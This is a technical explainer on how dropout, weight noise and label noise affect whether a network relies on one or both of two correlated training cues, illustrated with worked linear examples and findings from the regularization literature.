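# Whether dropout and noise regularization make a network use both of two correlated cues

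## Two cues that always agree in training

A neural network learns a task by adjusting its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, until its outputs match the known answers on a set of training examples. Dropout and other kinds of noise regularization randomly delete or perturb something at each training step, such as an input, an internal unit, a weight or a target answer. Practitioners use them because the resulting networks often do better on new examples. The noise also changes how a network solves its task, and this shows most clearly when the training data allow more than one solution.

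If every square in a set of training images is red, every ellipse green and every triangle blue, a network can sort the images into three classes by colour, by shape, or by some mixture. Colour and shape are both cues, meaning properties of the input that predict the right answer. They are confounded because they agree on every training example, so the training labels don't determine which one the network should use. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built training sets of this kind in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* On a grid with colours along one side and shapes along the other, their training images fill only the diagonal. They proved that every colour-only solution and every shape-only solution fits such a set, and that no solution is both, because the two give different answers everywhere off the diagonal.

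Nothing in the images marks one cue as the right one. In a small example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a three-layer network learned to separate stars from moons by their position in the picture. No network could have inferred from those images that shape was the intended cue. The right cue also depends on the classifier's purpose. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that if someone wanted to classify habitats from photographs of land and water birds, the background would be the relevant cue and the bird the distraction.

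When either cue is sufficient on its own, a network can hedge, drawing a substantial contribution from both, or commit, drawing nearly all of its output from one and ignoring the other. Whether noise in training leads to hedging depends on what the noise removes. One reason to expect hedging is that relying on a single cue looks risky when anything might be removed at random.

### The smallest version of the problem

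Let the label y be +1 or −1. Cue 1, say colour, reaches the model as the number a1·y, and cue 2, say shape, as a2·y, where a1 and a2 are positive and give the size of each cue. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

f = w1·a1·y + w2·a2·y = (c1 + c2)·y, with c1 = w1·a1 and c2 = w2·a2.

The numbers c1 and c2 are the contributions of the two cues. Since y² = 1, the squared loss (y − f)² equals (1 − c1 − c2)², which is zero whenever c1 + c2 = 1. With a1 = 2 and a2 = 1, a colour-only model (weights 0.5 and 0), a shape-only model (0 and 1) and an even split (0.25 and 0.5) all fit perfectly. So does a model with c1 = 3 and c2 = −2. There are infinitely many such solutions, and more data of the same kind doesn't narrow them down, because each new example gives the same equation. The logistic loss common in classification, ln(1 + exp(−y·f)), also depends only on c1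 + c2, so it leaves the split open too. Unlike the squared loss, it doesn't fix the total, because it keeps falling as the sum grows.

The relevant measure of how much the network uses a cue is the cue's contribution to the output, not its weight. If the colour input is twice as large as the shape input, equal weights give colour two thirds of the output.

Gradient descent nevertheless ends at one particular split. Each step changes w1 in proportion to a1 and w2 in proportion to a2, so the contributions grow in the ratio a1² to a2². If the weights start at zero and a1 = 2 and a2 = 1, training stops at c1 = 0.8 and c2 = 0.2. With a1 = 10 the split is about 0.99 to 0.01, so in practice the network commits to the first cue. This is the noise-free benchmark for the linear case. The larger cue gets more than its proportional share, by an amount that depends only on the cues' sizes.

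### Telling hedging from committing

Training accuracy cannot separate these models, so the cues have to come apart in a test. A neutralised-cue test removes or randomises one cue and leaves the other informative. With shape removed, the output is c1·y; with colour removed, it is c2·y. A conflict test makes the cues point to different answers. If colour points to y and shape to −y, the output is (c1 − c2)·y, and its sign follows whichever contribution is larger. For an object whose colour points to +1:

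| Split (c1, c2) | Cues agree | Shape removed | Colour removed | Shape points to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Measuring only accuracy loses much of this. The model with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 sides with colour in every conflict, just as the fully committed model does, yet it still gets the right answer, weakly, when colour is absent. Randomising colour also lowers accuracy more than removing it. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, randomise a cue by replacing its value with the value from another, independently drawn example. If colour is randomised this way in the 0.8/0.2 model, half the examples become conflicts, which the model gets wrong, so its accuracy drops to 50%, the same as that of a model that ignores shape.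 The raw outputs still average 0.2·y. Comparing the distribution of raw scores as well as accuracy, as Shah and colleagues do before concluding that a network ignores a cue, would therefore show that this model uses shape.

The conflict test is the more common of the two in work on images. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports results for a small convolutional network trained to name shapes while texture was a strong cue. The network was 89.4% accurate on images with the training pattern and 5.6% accurate on conflict images, where its answer matched the texture 87.9% of the time. The output of a nonlinear network like this one may not separate cleanly into c1 and c2, because the effect of one cue can depend on the other, so the two tests are used in place of those contributions.

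### Simplicity bias

Standard training tends to find simple models, so when cues are confounded, a network tends to rely on whichever is easiest to learn. Researchers measure ease of learning in several ways. Shah and colleagues count the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs in order to use the cue. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) measure how well a linear readout can recover each cue from an untrained network. They found that ranking cues this way predicted which of two redundant cues the trained network represented more strongly. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate a cue's availability to the network from its predictivity, which is how reliably it gives the right answer. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) describe a learner that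 moves to a more complex feature only when the gain in prediction outweighs the longer description. It would follow that such a learner never adopts a harder cue that merely repeats the easier one, however much data it has. This simplicity bias can be strong enough that Shah and colleagues found networks relying on the simplest cue alone, even when every cue was sufficient. In the linear example, a larger a1 corresponds to an easier cue. Noise has to overcome this bias to produce hedging.

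### How noise enters a training step

An ordinary training step takes a small batch of examples, computes the network's outputs and loss, finds the gradient (the direction to move each weight to lower the loss), and adjusts the weights slightly. Each kind of noise alters one of these steps.

Input dropout sets each input to zero independently with probability q = 1 − p, drawing again for each example, and divides the surviving inputs by p so that the average input stays the same. Here p is the probability of keeping an input, but *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee, 2019) uses p for the probability of dropping one, as do some other works. In the two-cue example each cue is a single input, so input dropout removes whole cues. In a photograph, by contrast, colour is spread over thousands of pixels, and deleting a fifth of them at random leaves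 the colour easy to see.

Hidden-unit dropout does the same to the units inside the network. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues omitted each hidden unit with probability 0.5 every time the network processed a training example, so each example trained a different thinned network that shared its weights with the others. At test time they used every unit and halved the outgoing weights. Dividing the kept units' outputs by p, the probability of keeping a unit, during training instead has the same effect.

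Training with weight noise means adding a small random perturbation to the weights, computing the gradient there, and applying it to the original weights. Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022) analyse this procedure in *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*, drawing a new Gaussian perturbation at each step.

Fresh label noise is added to the target rather than to the network. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) studies a version in which each step adds a new random error, +σ or −σ, to the correct label before computing the gradient. In a dataset with wrong labels, by contrast, the same errors come back on every pass, so the network can memorise them.

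### What noise adds to the loss

Training on noisy steps amounts, on average, to training without noise on a different loss. Suppose the noise changes the model's output from f to f + n, where n averages to zero. The squared loss is then

(y − f − n)² = (y − f)² − 2n·(y − f) + n².

The middle term averages to zero over many draws, leaving the plain loss plus a noise penalty, the average of n², which is the variance of the output. With confounded cues, the plain loss is the same all along the line c1 + c2 = 1, so even a small penalty can decide between the splits, provided its size differs from one split to another. For example, under input dropout with p = 0.5, a colour-only model outputs either 2 or 0 where the target is 1, so its loss is 1 on every step even though it fits perfectly without noise.

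Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, show that input dropout in linear regression, averaged over the dropout noise, is equivalent to ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, with a stronger penalty on the weights of inputs that vary more. Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, also find a weighted ridge penalty when Gaussian noise is added to the training data of a model whose first layer stays random. The shape of the penalty depends on the loss, though. Helmbold and Long (2015), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, show that under the logistic loss the dropout penalty does not always increase as a single weight grows, so conclusions from the squared loss do not necessarily carry over.

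Fresh label noise fits this account less neatly. Adding an error to the target instead of the output gives an average loss of (y − f)² + σ². Since σ² is the same for every setting of the weights, the averaged loss does not favour one split over another. Damian and colleagues attribute the effect to how the weights move during training. The noisy targets keep perturbing the weights, which drift over many steps as if training also penalised sharp regions of the loss, where a small change in the weights raises it quickly.

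### Why dropout's inventors expected it to help

The argument for hidden-unit dropout predates most of this analysis and concerns how units depend on one another. In ordinary training, each unit changes in whatever way lowers the loss given what all the others are doing, so some units end up correcting the mistakes of others. Hinton and colleagues called this co-adaptation. A co-adapted unit is useful only alongside several specific others, and the combination fits the training data but fails on new examples. If a random half of the other units is missing each time, a unit has to be useful in many different combinations. Srivastava and colleagues compared this to conspiracies, where ten plots of five people each are more likely to do damage than one that needs fifty people to act correctly. As evidence, they trained a small network to reproduce images of handwritten digits and showed what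 its units had learned. Units trained with dropout detected edges, strokes and spots, while single units trained without it did not seem to detect anything meaningful.

That claim is about units and doesn't establish which cues the network uses. If every hidden unit detects colour, any unit can drop out and the rest still carry the answer. No unit depends on a particular partner, yet the network ignores shape completely. Srivastava and colleagues argued that making many copies of each unit is a poor defence against dropout, for the same reason that simple repetition is a poor code for a noisy channel. But a more efficient code could still encode only colour.

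Hidden-unit dropout might even work against a second cue. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that in small networks trained on several artificial tasks at once, the effective number of features fell steadily as the dropout rate rose, by up to half. It suggests that each feature has to occupy several units to survive dropout, which leaves less room for others. The fall was sharper in narrow networks than in wide ones, which is consistent with this explanation.

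## Dropout on the inputs when the cues always agree

Input dropout produces hedging most clearly in the two-cue example, where a model that uses only colour has no information whenever dropout deletes the colour input. The argument weakens when a cue occupies many inputs.

### The average loss

Input dropout multiplies each of the contributions c1 (colour) and c2 (shape) by its own random factor, r1 or r2, which equals 1/p with probability p and 0 with probability q. The output becomes

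f = (r1·c1 + r2·c2)·y.

The average of each factor is p × 1/p = 1, so the average output is still (c1 + c2)·y. The average of the factor's square is p × 1/p² = 1/p, so its variance is 1/p − 1 = q/p. Because dropout draws the two factors independently, the variances of the two terms add up, and the output has variance (q/p)(c1² + c2²). That variance is the noise penalty, so

average loss = (1 − c1 − c2)² + (q/p)(c1² + c2²).

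The first term depends only on the total, c1 + c2, while the second also depends on how the cues divide it. The sum of squares is s² if one cue supplies the whole total s, and s²/2 if each supplies half. An even split therefore halves the penalty without changing the fit.

The best total is a little below 1, because shrinking both contributions reduces the penalty. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to c1 to zero gives 1 − c1 − c2 = (q/p)·c1, and the same holds with c2 on the right. So c1 = c2 = p/(1 + p), and the loss there is q/(1 + p). If the model uses only one cue, that cue's best contribution is p and the loss is q.

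With p = 1/2, the even split gives each cue a contribution of 1/3 and a loss of 1/3, against 1/2 for the best one-cue model. Going through the four possible deletions, which are equally likely, shows where the difference comes from:

| Inputs kept | Output with colour only (1/2, 0) | Squared error | Output with an even split (1/3, 1/3) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0 | 4/3 | 1/9 |
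| Colour | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/9 |
| Shape | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/9 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 1/2 | | 1/3 |

An even split between the cues never gives exactly the right output, but the error is large only when both cues are missing. Milder dropout also leads to an even split. At a keep probability of p = 0.9, each cue contributes about 0.47, and the loss is about 0.053, compared with 0.1 when the network uses only one cue.

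*Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) derives the general form of this penalty for a family of models that includes linear and logistic regression. The penalty adds up each input's squared weight times its squared value and does not depend on the labels. The two-cue figures here and below are direct calculations, not published results.

### Why the size of a cue drops out

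Weight decay, the usual alternative to dropout, adds a multiple of w1² + w2² to the loss, or c1²/a1² + c2²/a2² in terms of the contributions. A larger cue can make the same contribution with a smaller weight, so it adds less to the penalty. At the minimum, c1/a1² = c2/a2², so if colour is three times as large as shape, it contributes nine times as much to the output.

Gradient descent from zero weights also reaches that 9 to 1 ratio without any regularization. Weight decay reduces the total but doesn't change the split. Dropout's penalty is (q/p)(a1²·w1² + a2²·w2²), and the factors a1² and a2² exactly cancel the larger cue's advantage, so the two cues contribute equally whatever their sizes.

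*A Bayesian encourages dropout* (2014) calls this insensitivity to scale a desirable property that ordinary weight decay lacks. In *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, Helmbold and Long (2017) proved that the property extends beyond linear models to deep networks of rectified linear units trained with the squared loss. If someone records an input in seconds instead of minutes, the first layer's weights can undo the change under every pattern of deletions, so the best achievable dropout loss stays the same. By contrast, they showed that when a network with one hidden layer is trained with weight decay on a simple two-example task, the only optimum has every weight at zero if the input is small enough relative to the strength of the decay.

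These results concern the minimum of the loss, and training may stop before it gets there. Helmbold and Long note that rescaling the inputs might change both the speed of convergence and which minimum training reaches. The effect on speed is large in the two-cue example when a1 = 10, a2 = 1 and p = 0.9. Gradient descent on the average loss first brings the total close to its best value, almost entirely through colour, and then moves the split towards even about 500 times more slowly. If training ended after the first stage, colour would contribute about 0.9 and shape about 0.01, so the model would be committed to colour even though the loss has its minimum at an even split.

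### The logistic loss

The results differ under the logistic loss, because it keeps falling as the output grows. An output of zero gives a loss of ln 2, about 0.69.

Suppose the model uses only colour, and the weight on colour keeps growing. When dropout keeps colour, the loss shrinks towards zero. When dropout deletes colour, the output is zero and the loss is ln 2, however large the weight. The average loss therefore approaches q·ln 2. In their earlier paper on linear classifiers, Helmbold and Long proved that the dropout penalty on a single growing weight, with the others at zero, never exceeds this value. They also showed that when k inputs all push towards the right answer and their weights grow together, the limit is exactly q^k·ln 2, because the output is zero only when dropout deletes all k.

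At p = 1/2 the limit is 0.35 for one cue and 0.17 for two. At p = 0.9 it is 0.069 for one and 0.0069 for two. Adding the second cue multiplies the remaining loss by q, whereas under the squared loss a second cue could never cut the remaining loss by more than half.

Helmbold and Long proved that under the logistic loss at p = 1/2, if one weight is positive and both inputs push the prediction the same way, the dropout penalty initially falls as the other weight rises from zero. A ridge penalty never does this. Under the squared loss, using shape helps because the model can then rely less on colour, but under the logistic loss the penalty falls even if colour's contribution stays fixed. For example, if colour contributes 4, raising shape's contribution from 0 to 1 lowers the penalty from 0.33 to 0.20.

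Helmbold and Long interpret this as dropout encouraging the smaller weights to grow and contribute more to the prediction. Elsewhere in the paper they describe dropout as favouring a single large weight, but that preference arises on different data, where the inputs sometimes push the prediction in opposite directions.

The logistic loss, however, favors an even split less firmly than the squared loss does. Helmbold and Long showed that the dropout loss has a unique finite minimum only if every input sometimes points to the wrong answer. Confounded cues never point to the wrong answer, so larger weights always lower the loss and training never reaches a final set of weights. The loss approaches the same limit, 0.17, for any split in which both contributions keep growing, including 9 to 1.

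For a given total contribution from the two cues, an even split still gives the lowest average loss. With a total of 4 and p = 1/2, the average loss is 0.347 if colour supplies everything, 0.220 if it supplies 80%, and 0.182 if the cues contribute equally. But training does not fix the total, and gradient descent raises the larger cue's contribution first. Late in training, the gap between the two contributions settles near 2p·ln(a1/a2) while both keep growing. For a1 = 10, a2 = 1 and p = 1/2, that gap is about 2.3. Shape's share of the output therefore slowly approaches a half, whereas without dropout it would stay at 1%. Colour's contribution is always larger, though, so if the cues conflicted, the model's prediction would always follow colour.

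The usual approximation to the dropout penalty leaves out almost all of the incentive for a confident model that uses only one cue to add the second. To make the penalty easier to interpret, Wager and colleagues replaced it with a quadratic formula that multiplies each squared contribution by P(1 − P), where P is the model's predicted probability of one of the two classes. That factor approaches zero as the model becomes confident. For a colour-only model with a contribution of 10 and p = 1/2, the formula gives a penalty of about 0.002, while the exact value is 0.35. Wager and colleagues found the approximation accurate through most of training on a text-classification task and somewhat worse once predictions became very confident.

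### Cues that appear only sometimes

So far both cues have been present in every example, but a shape might be visible in only a few images and agree with colour whenever it appears. Helmbold and Long's bound on the penalty for a single weight is proportional to how often the input is non-zero, so dropout penalises the weight of a rare cue only slightly. Weight decay penalises a weight equally however often its input is active.

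Wager and colleagues tested the difference in a simulation with 75 training examples. All the signal was in 50 features, each active 4% of the time, among 1,000 uninformative features that were always active. On test examples with at least one active informative feature, logistic regression was 73% accurate with dropout and 66% accurate with weight decay. Over all test examples, the accuracies were only 55% and 53%, because most examples had no signal. The simulation included no strong common cue, so it supports the claim that dropout lets a rare cue get a large weight, but not that it would do so when a common cue already gives the answer.

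### Training for inputs that go missing

The idea of protecting a model against a missing input is older than dropout. *Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning* (Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum, 2006) recounts an example from Dean Pomerleau, who trained neural networks to steer a vehicle. On one dirt road, the network drove well in one direction but swerved from side to side in the other. It had learned to steer mostly by a ditch, which had always been on the right in training but was on the left after the vehicle turned around. The edges of the road were visible throughout, but only faintly, and the network had not learned to steer by them.

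Sutton and colleagues reproduced the problem in logistic regression. They generated ten independent features, each weakly related to the label, and one strong feature equal to α times the sum of the ten, plus a little noise. After training on 1,000 examples, they removed the strong feature. When α was small, this made no difference. When α was large, accuracy fell sharply, although the weak features together still carried the same information. They had trained with regularization, and if they used weight decay, the arithmetic above predicts the drop. Ignoring the noise, weight decay would give the strong feature 10α² times the contribution of the weak ones combined, which is 1,000 to 1 at α = 10.

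Sutton and colleagues trained separate models on groups of competing features and then averaged them. In the two-cue example, averaging a colour-only model and a shape-only model gives contributions of 0.5 and 0.5. Ordinary training could also have reached those weights, since they fit the data perfectly, but nothing in ordinary training favours them. Sutton and colleagues likewise note that one of their averaging methods can only produce models that ordinary training could have reached. On a task of finding names in news text, the averaged model scored 86.61 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, against 85.45 for a single model trained on all the features. They did not delete any features from that test set, so the gain is evidence that undertrained weights also hurt performance on ordinary text.

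In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained a classifier to withstand the worst deletion of inputs instead of a random one. For each example, an adversary deletes the K inputs that contribute most to the right answer. They used the hinge loss, which is zero once the output reaches 1 in the right direction. With two cues and K = 1, the adversary always removes the larger contribution, so the loss reaches zero only if each cue contributes at least 1 by itself. This is stronger hedging than the 1/3 and 1/3 that dropout produces. Again, the cues' sizes don't matter, as long as the hinge loss outweighs the penalty on large weights.

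Globerson and Roweis tested the method on a task they built with 20 features, one much more informative than the rest, and deleted that feature from the test data with increasing probability. A standard support vector machine made more errors as the probability rose, while the adversarially trained classifier's error stayed roughly constant. The adversarially trained classifier also lost less accuracy on handwritten digits with up to 150 pixels missing. For the digits, they chose K using held-out images with the same number of missing pixels as the test images, so the comparison assumes some knowledge of how many pixels will be missing.

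Random and worst-case deletion are closely related. Blanchet and Kang (2020), in *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal*, consider a game in which an adversary corrupts the inputs of a generalized linear model by multiplying them by random errors. The most damaging errors delete each input independently with a fixed probability, as dropout does, so training with dropout is the best defence in that game. The independence matters when a cue spans several inputs. For example, a camera that loses its colour loses it in every pixel at once, but independent deletions would almost never remove the colour from every pixel together.

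### Sharing per input, not per cue

Suppose colour still occupies one input but shape occupies nine, each a full copy of the shape signal. The dropout penalty is now q/p times the sum of ten squared contributions. It is smallest when all ten are equal, so shape supplies 90% of the output. At p = 1/2 each input contributes 1/11, so shape contributes 0.82 in total and colour 0.09. Ignoring colour would raise the loss only from 1/11 to 1/10.

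If the ten inputs are equally large, gradient descent from zero weights gives the same 9 to 1 split without any dropout. Dropout cancels the effect of differences in input size, but not the effect of how many inputs carry each cue. The table compares the contributions of colour and shape under four kinds of training. Cue dropout, in the last row, deletes all of a cue's inputs together.

| Training | Colour three times larger, one input each | Equal sizes, colour in one input and shape in nine |
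|---|---|---|
| No noise, from zero weights | 9 to 1 | 1 to 9 |
| Weight decay | 9 to 1 | 1 to 9 |
| Input dropout | 1 to 1 | 1 to 9 |
| Cue dropout | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The split under input dropout also depends on how the data is recorded. The nine shape inputs are copies, so replacing them with their average would lose no information, but dropout would then split the output evenly between the two cues again.

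When each cue is copied across many inputs, using both lowers the loss very little. If n identical inputs carry the answer, the lowest average loss is q/(q + n·p). Srivastava and colleagues give 0.8 as a typical keep probability for image patches and other real-valued inputs, and they used 0.9 in their experiments on small colour photographs. At p = 0.8, with one input per cue, adding a second cue lowers the loss from 0.2 to 0.11. With 100 pixels per cue, it lowers the loss from about 0.0025 to 0.0012. An even split is still best when the cues occupy equal numbers of pixels, but the loss is so nearly flat that dropout does little to correct any tendency to favour the easier cue. Under the logistic loss, the limit for a single 100-pixel cue is 0.2^100 · ln 2, which is effectively zero.

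Cue dropout, which deletes all nine shape inputs together with probability q and colour independently with the same probability, removes this problem. The penalty then depends on the squares of the two cues' total contributions, and at q = 1/2 the best total is again 1/3 for each. In *Feature Dropout*, Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2023) found a related effect in networks learning from images without labels. Deleting an overlaid digit, letter or shape part of the time helped the network learn the picture underneath, and at moderate deletion rates the network still learned the overlay.

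The difficulty is knowing which inputs belong to which cue. Tamkin and colleagues added the overlays themselves, and Sutton and colleagues chose their groups of features by hand, from experience with the data. A video has separate channels for picture and sound, so the groups are obvious. In an ordinary photograph, nobody can list the pixels that carry an object's texture but not its shape, because many pixels carry both.

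## Dropout on the inputs when the cues sometimes disagree

In most real data, one cue is a little less reliable than the other. Suppose colour (cue A) matches the label on every training example, while shape (cue B) matches it on 90% of them. The best fit then uses colour alone, and training without noise under the squared loss eventually reaches it. Training with input dropout also gives shape some weight.

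### The best split between a perfect cue and a 90% cue

Shape is right with probability 0.9 and wrong with probability 0.1, so its correlation with the label is r = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Write cA and cB for the two contributions. In the label's direction, the output is cA + cB when the cues agree and cA − cB when they disagree. The average squared loss without noise is

(1 − cA)² − 2r·cB·(1 − cA) + cB²,

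which is zero only at cA = 1 and cB = 0. Gradient descent takes a while to get there. If the cues are equally large and the weights start at zero, the contributions first approach 0.5 each, and then move towards colour alone nine times more slowly. A model that stops training early therefore still uses shape, even without dropout.

Dropout adds the same penalty as before, k·(cA² + cB²), where k = q/p. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives (1 + k)·cA + r·cB = 1 and r·cA + (1 + k)·cB = r. The solution is

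cA = (1 + k − r²)/D and cB = k·r/D, with D = (1 + k)² − r².

If r = 1, this is the even split for cues that always agree. For r = 0.8:

| Keep probability p | Colour, cA | Shape, cB | cB as a share of cA | Output when the cues disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no dropout) | 1 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 19% | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 33% | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 59% | 0.17 |
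| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 77% | 0.02 |

Dropout on the inputs favours a model that uses both cues over one that uses only colour. At p = 1/2, dropout deletes colour and keeps shape on a quarter of the training steps, and a colour-only model has a squared error of 1 on those steps. The two-cue model outputs 0.48 in whichever direction shape points, and because shape is usually right, its squared error on those steps averages 0.46. Over all steps, the loss is 0.40 for the two-cue model and 0.50 for the best colour-only model. But when both cues are present, a model trained without noise gives exactly the right output every time, while the two-cue model gives 0.64 when the cues agree and only 0.17 when they don't.

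Li, Schmidt-Hieber and Wu (2024), in *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models*, give the solution for any number of inputs. Its weights, multiplied by p, match the table's, because they don't rescale the inputs that dropout keeps. They also prove that, with a small enough fixed learning rate, the weights settle into the same probability distribution wherever they start, even if the cues agree on every example. Without dropout, the starting point would decide the split between the cues in that case. They cite an earlier proof that, for many datasets, dropout keeps the weights fluctuating at a fixed learning rate, so the table gives the weights that minimize the average loss, which may differ from the weights at any particular step.

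### When the worse cue wins

In the table, colour always contributes more than shape, so the model predicts every example correctly. Its predictions can become wrong when shape occupies several inputs, because dropout spreads weight across inputs, regardless of which cue they carry. At p = 1/2, three identical copies of shape are enough to outweigh colour, with a total contribution of 0.39 against colour's 0.34. The model then follows shape whenever the two cues disagree and gets 10% of examples wrong, even though colour is correct on all of them.

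In their paper on linear classifiers, Helmbold and Long prove that something similar happens under the logistic loss. They define a source (a rule for generating examples) called P8. Each example has an even number n of inputs, every input is +1 or −1, and the label is always +1. The first input is right 90% of the time. Of the other n − 1 inputs, a random n/2 are right in each example and the remaining n/2 − 1 are wrong. A majority vote of these n − 1 inputs is therefore always right, by a single vote, even though each input alone is right only slightly more than half the time (50.4% at n = 126).

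Helmbold and Long prove that weight decay learns the vote and classifies every example correctly if its strength λ is at most 1/(30n). Dropout at q = 1/2 instead relies on the first input, and misclassifies at least 10% of examples for every even n above 125. They prove the same for n = 4 and conjecture that it holds for every even n from 4 up.

The vote is fragile because its margin is always one voter. If each voter has weight w, the rest cancel in pairs and the vote contributes only w, so the first input determines every prediction once its weight exceeds w. Deleting voters at random also makes the vote unreliable. With n = 126 and half the inputs deleted on average, the surviving voters give the right answer 50% of the time, tie 7% of the time and give the wrong answer 43% of the time. The first input is right 90% of the time when it survives.

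Under the squared loss, very little dropout is enough to cause this. By direct calculation for n = 126, the first input overtakes the vote at a drop rate of about 0.4%. Weight decay of matching strength would fail too, because every input in P8 has size 1, so dropout and weight decay impose the same penalty under the squared loss. Helmbold and Long's theorems, however, compare heavy dropout with very light weight decay, since the limit on λ at n = 126 is about 0.00026.

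The paper controls for this by testing the same dropout and weight decay strengths on a second source, where dropout does better. There the first input is almost never wrong but extremely small, and the others are large but right only slightly more than half the time. Dropout at q = 1/2 follows the accurate input and errs only when that input does. Weight decay with λ = 1/(30n) errs on at least 30% of examples once n is large enough, because using such a small input requires a very large weight. Dropout's insensitivity to input size, described in the previous section, here favours the more reliable cue. So which method does better depends on the source, and P8 doesn't show that dropout is worse in general.

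In both the two-cue table and *Altitude Training* (Wager, Fithian and colleagues, 2014), dropout favors inputs that predict well when others are missing. In the table, the ratio of cB to cA approaches r as the drop rate approaches 1, so each cue's share reflects how well it predicts alone. *Altitude Training* describes a similar limit for logistic regression, where extreme dropout is closely related to naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the inputs as independent once the label is known. That is a poor way to weight an input that is useful only in combination with the others.

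The same paper also has a result that favours dropout. It shows that if the words in a document occur independently given the topic, deleting words at random leaves the best decision boundary unchanged. With long documents, dropout also speeds up learning from limited data if the signal isn't concentrated in a few words. P8 violates the independence assumption, because exactly n/2 of its voters are right in each example. The colour and shape example has only two inputs, so its signal is highly concentrated.

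### Why opposing contributions are expensive

Suppose one input contributes 3 towards one label and another contributes 2 towards the other, so the output is 1. With dropout at p = 1/2, the output becomes 2, 6, −4 or 0 with equal probability. The average absolute value is then 3, compared with 1 without dropout. For large outputs, the dropout penalty under the logistic loss is roughly half that gap, so here the penalty is about 1, and it doubles if both weights double. If both inputs favor the same label instead, the four outputs are 10, 6, 4 and 0. Their average absolute value is 5, the same as without dropout, so the gap disappears.

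Helmbold and Long prove this in general for two inputs. If the contributions have opposite signs on even one example that the source can produce, then scaling up both weights sends the penalty to infinity. If the contributions always agree in sign, the penalty stays bounded, as in the previous section. In P8, with equal positive weights on the voters, n/2 − 1 of them oppose the rest on every example, so a confident vote incurs a very large penalty.

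Their smaller data distribution shows the effect with only two inputs. It has three equally likely examples, (10, −1), (1.1, −1) and (−1, 1.1), all with the label +1. Equal positive weights classify all three correctly, as does weight decay with λ up to 1/50, but dropout with q of at least 1/3 gets at least one wrong. When dropout deletes the first input, the second favors the wrong label on two of the three examples. This pushes the second input's weight down until it can no longer outweigh the first input on the third example.

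### One large weight or several shared ones

These results explain why Helmbold and Long say that dropout spreads the prediction across the inputs when the weighted inputs agree in sign on the training examples, but favours a single large weight when they often disagree.

Whether two cues can share the prediction depends on the signs of their contributions, meaning each weight times its input. Two cues that always point to opposite labels can still share it, because a negative weight on one of them aligns their contributions. If the cues agree only sometimes, no fixed pair of weights can align their contributions on every example. Wager and colleagues (2013) describe a similar condition for rare cues, which dropout favors only if they work together with the other cues to give confident predictions whenever they appear.

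The colour and shape example with r = 0.8 falls between these cases. Colour is never wrong and shape disagrees with it on 10% of examples, so under the logistic loss with dropout, only colour's contribution grows without limit. Shape's contribution settles at p·ln 9, or about 1.1 at p = 1/2. Once colour's contribution is large, shape matters only on the steps where dropout has deleted colour, and on those steps the best output is ln 9, the log-odds of a cue that is right 90% of the time.

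Dropout makes less difference with the logistic loss than it did with the squared loss. With p = 1/2, long training leaves shape with a contribution of about 1.1 whether or not it uses dropout. Without dropout, this happens because the tiny remaining losses on agreeing and disagreeing examples have to balance as colour's contribution grows. In both cases shape's share of the output shrinks towards zero as training continues, and colour wins every conflict. The protection in the table above therefore depends on the squared loss.

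### Ridge regression and spurious correlations

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study the same trade-off for ridge regression with many inputs. They divide each input into a core part, which determines the label up to noise, and a spurious part, which is correlated with the label only through the core part. To measure reliance on the spurious part, they use a neutralised-cue test, replacing the core part with one from an independent example and computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label. In the two-cue example, this covariance equals r·cB, which is 0.19 at p = 1/2.

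Without regularization, and with enough examples to determine the weights, the expected reliance is zero. A ridge penalty makes it positive. As the penalty gets stronger, reliance rises and then falls back to zero, because a very strong penalty shrinks the whole output. Similarly, r·cB in the two-cue example rises to a peak of 0.20 at p = 0.625 and then declines.

Bombari and Mondelli also prove that the ridge strength with the lowest test error, on data from the same distribution as the training data, lies in the range where reliance on the spurious part is still rising. The proof requires many more examples than inputs, and core inputs that are uncorrelated and equally variable. Under those conditions, tuning the penalty on ordinary held-out data will select a model that uses the spurious part, because that part helps prediction on such data, just as a blue background helps a model recognise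 boats when most boats have one.

Bombari and Mondelli's theorems concern ridge regression, but the result should carry over to input dropout in linear regression, which amounts to ridge with every input rescaled to the same size. In their units, a drop rate of 10% corresponds to λ of about 0.11, and 50% to λ = 1. In their simulation with Gaussian data, reliance keeps rising until λ is around 1, so it would keep rising with the drop rate up to about 50%.

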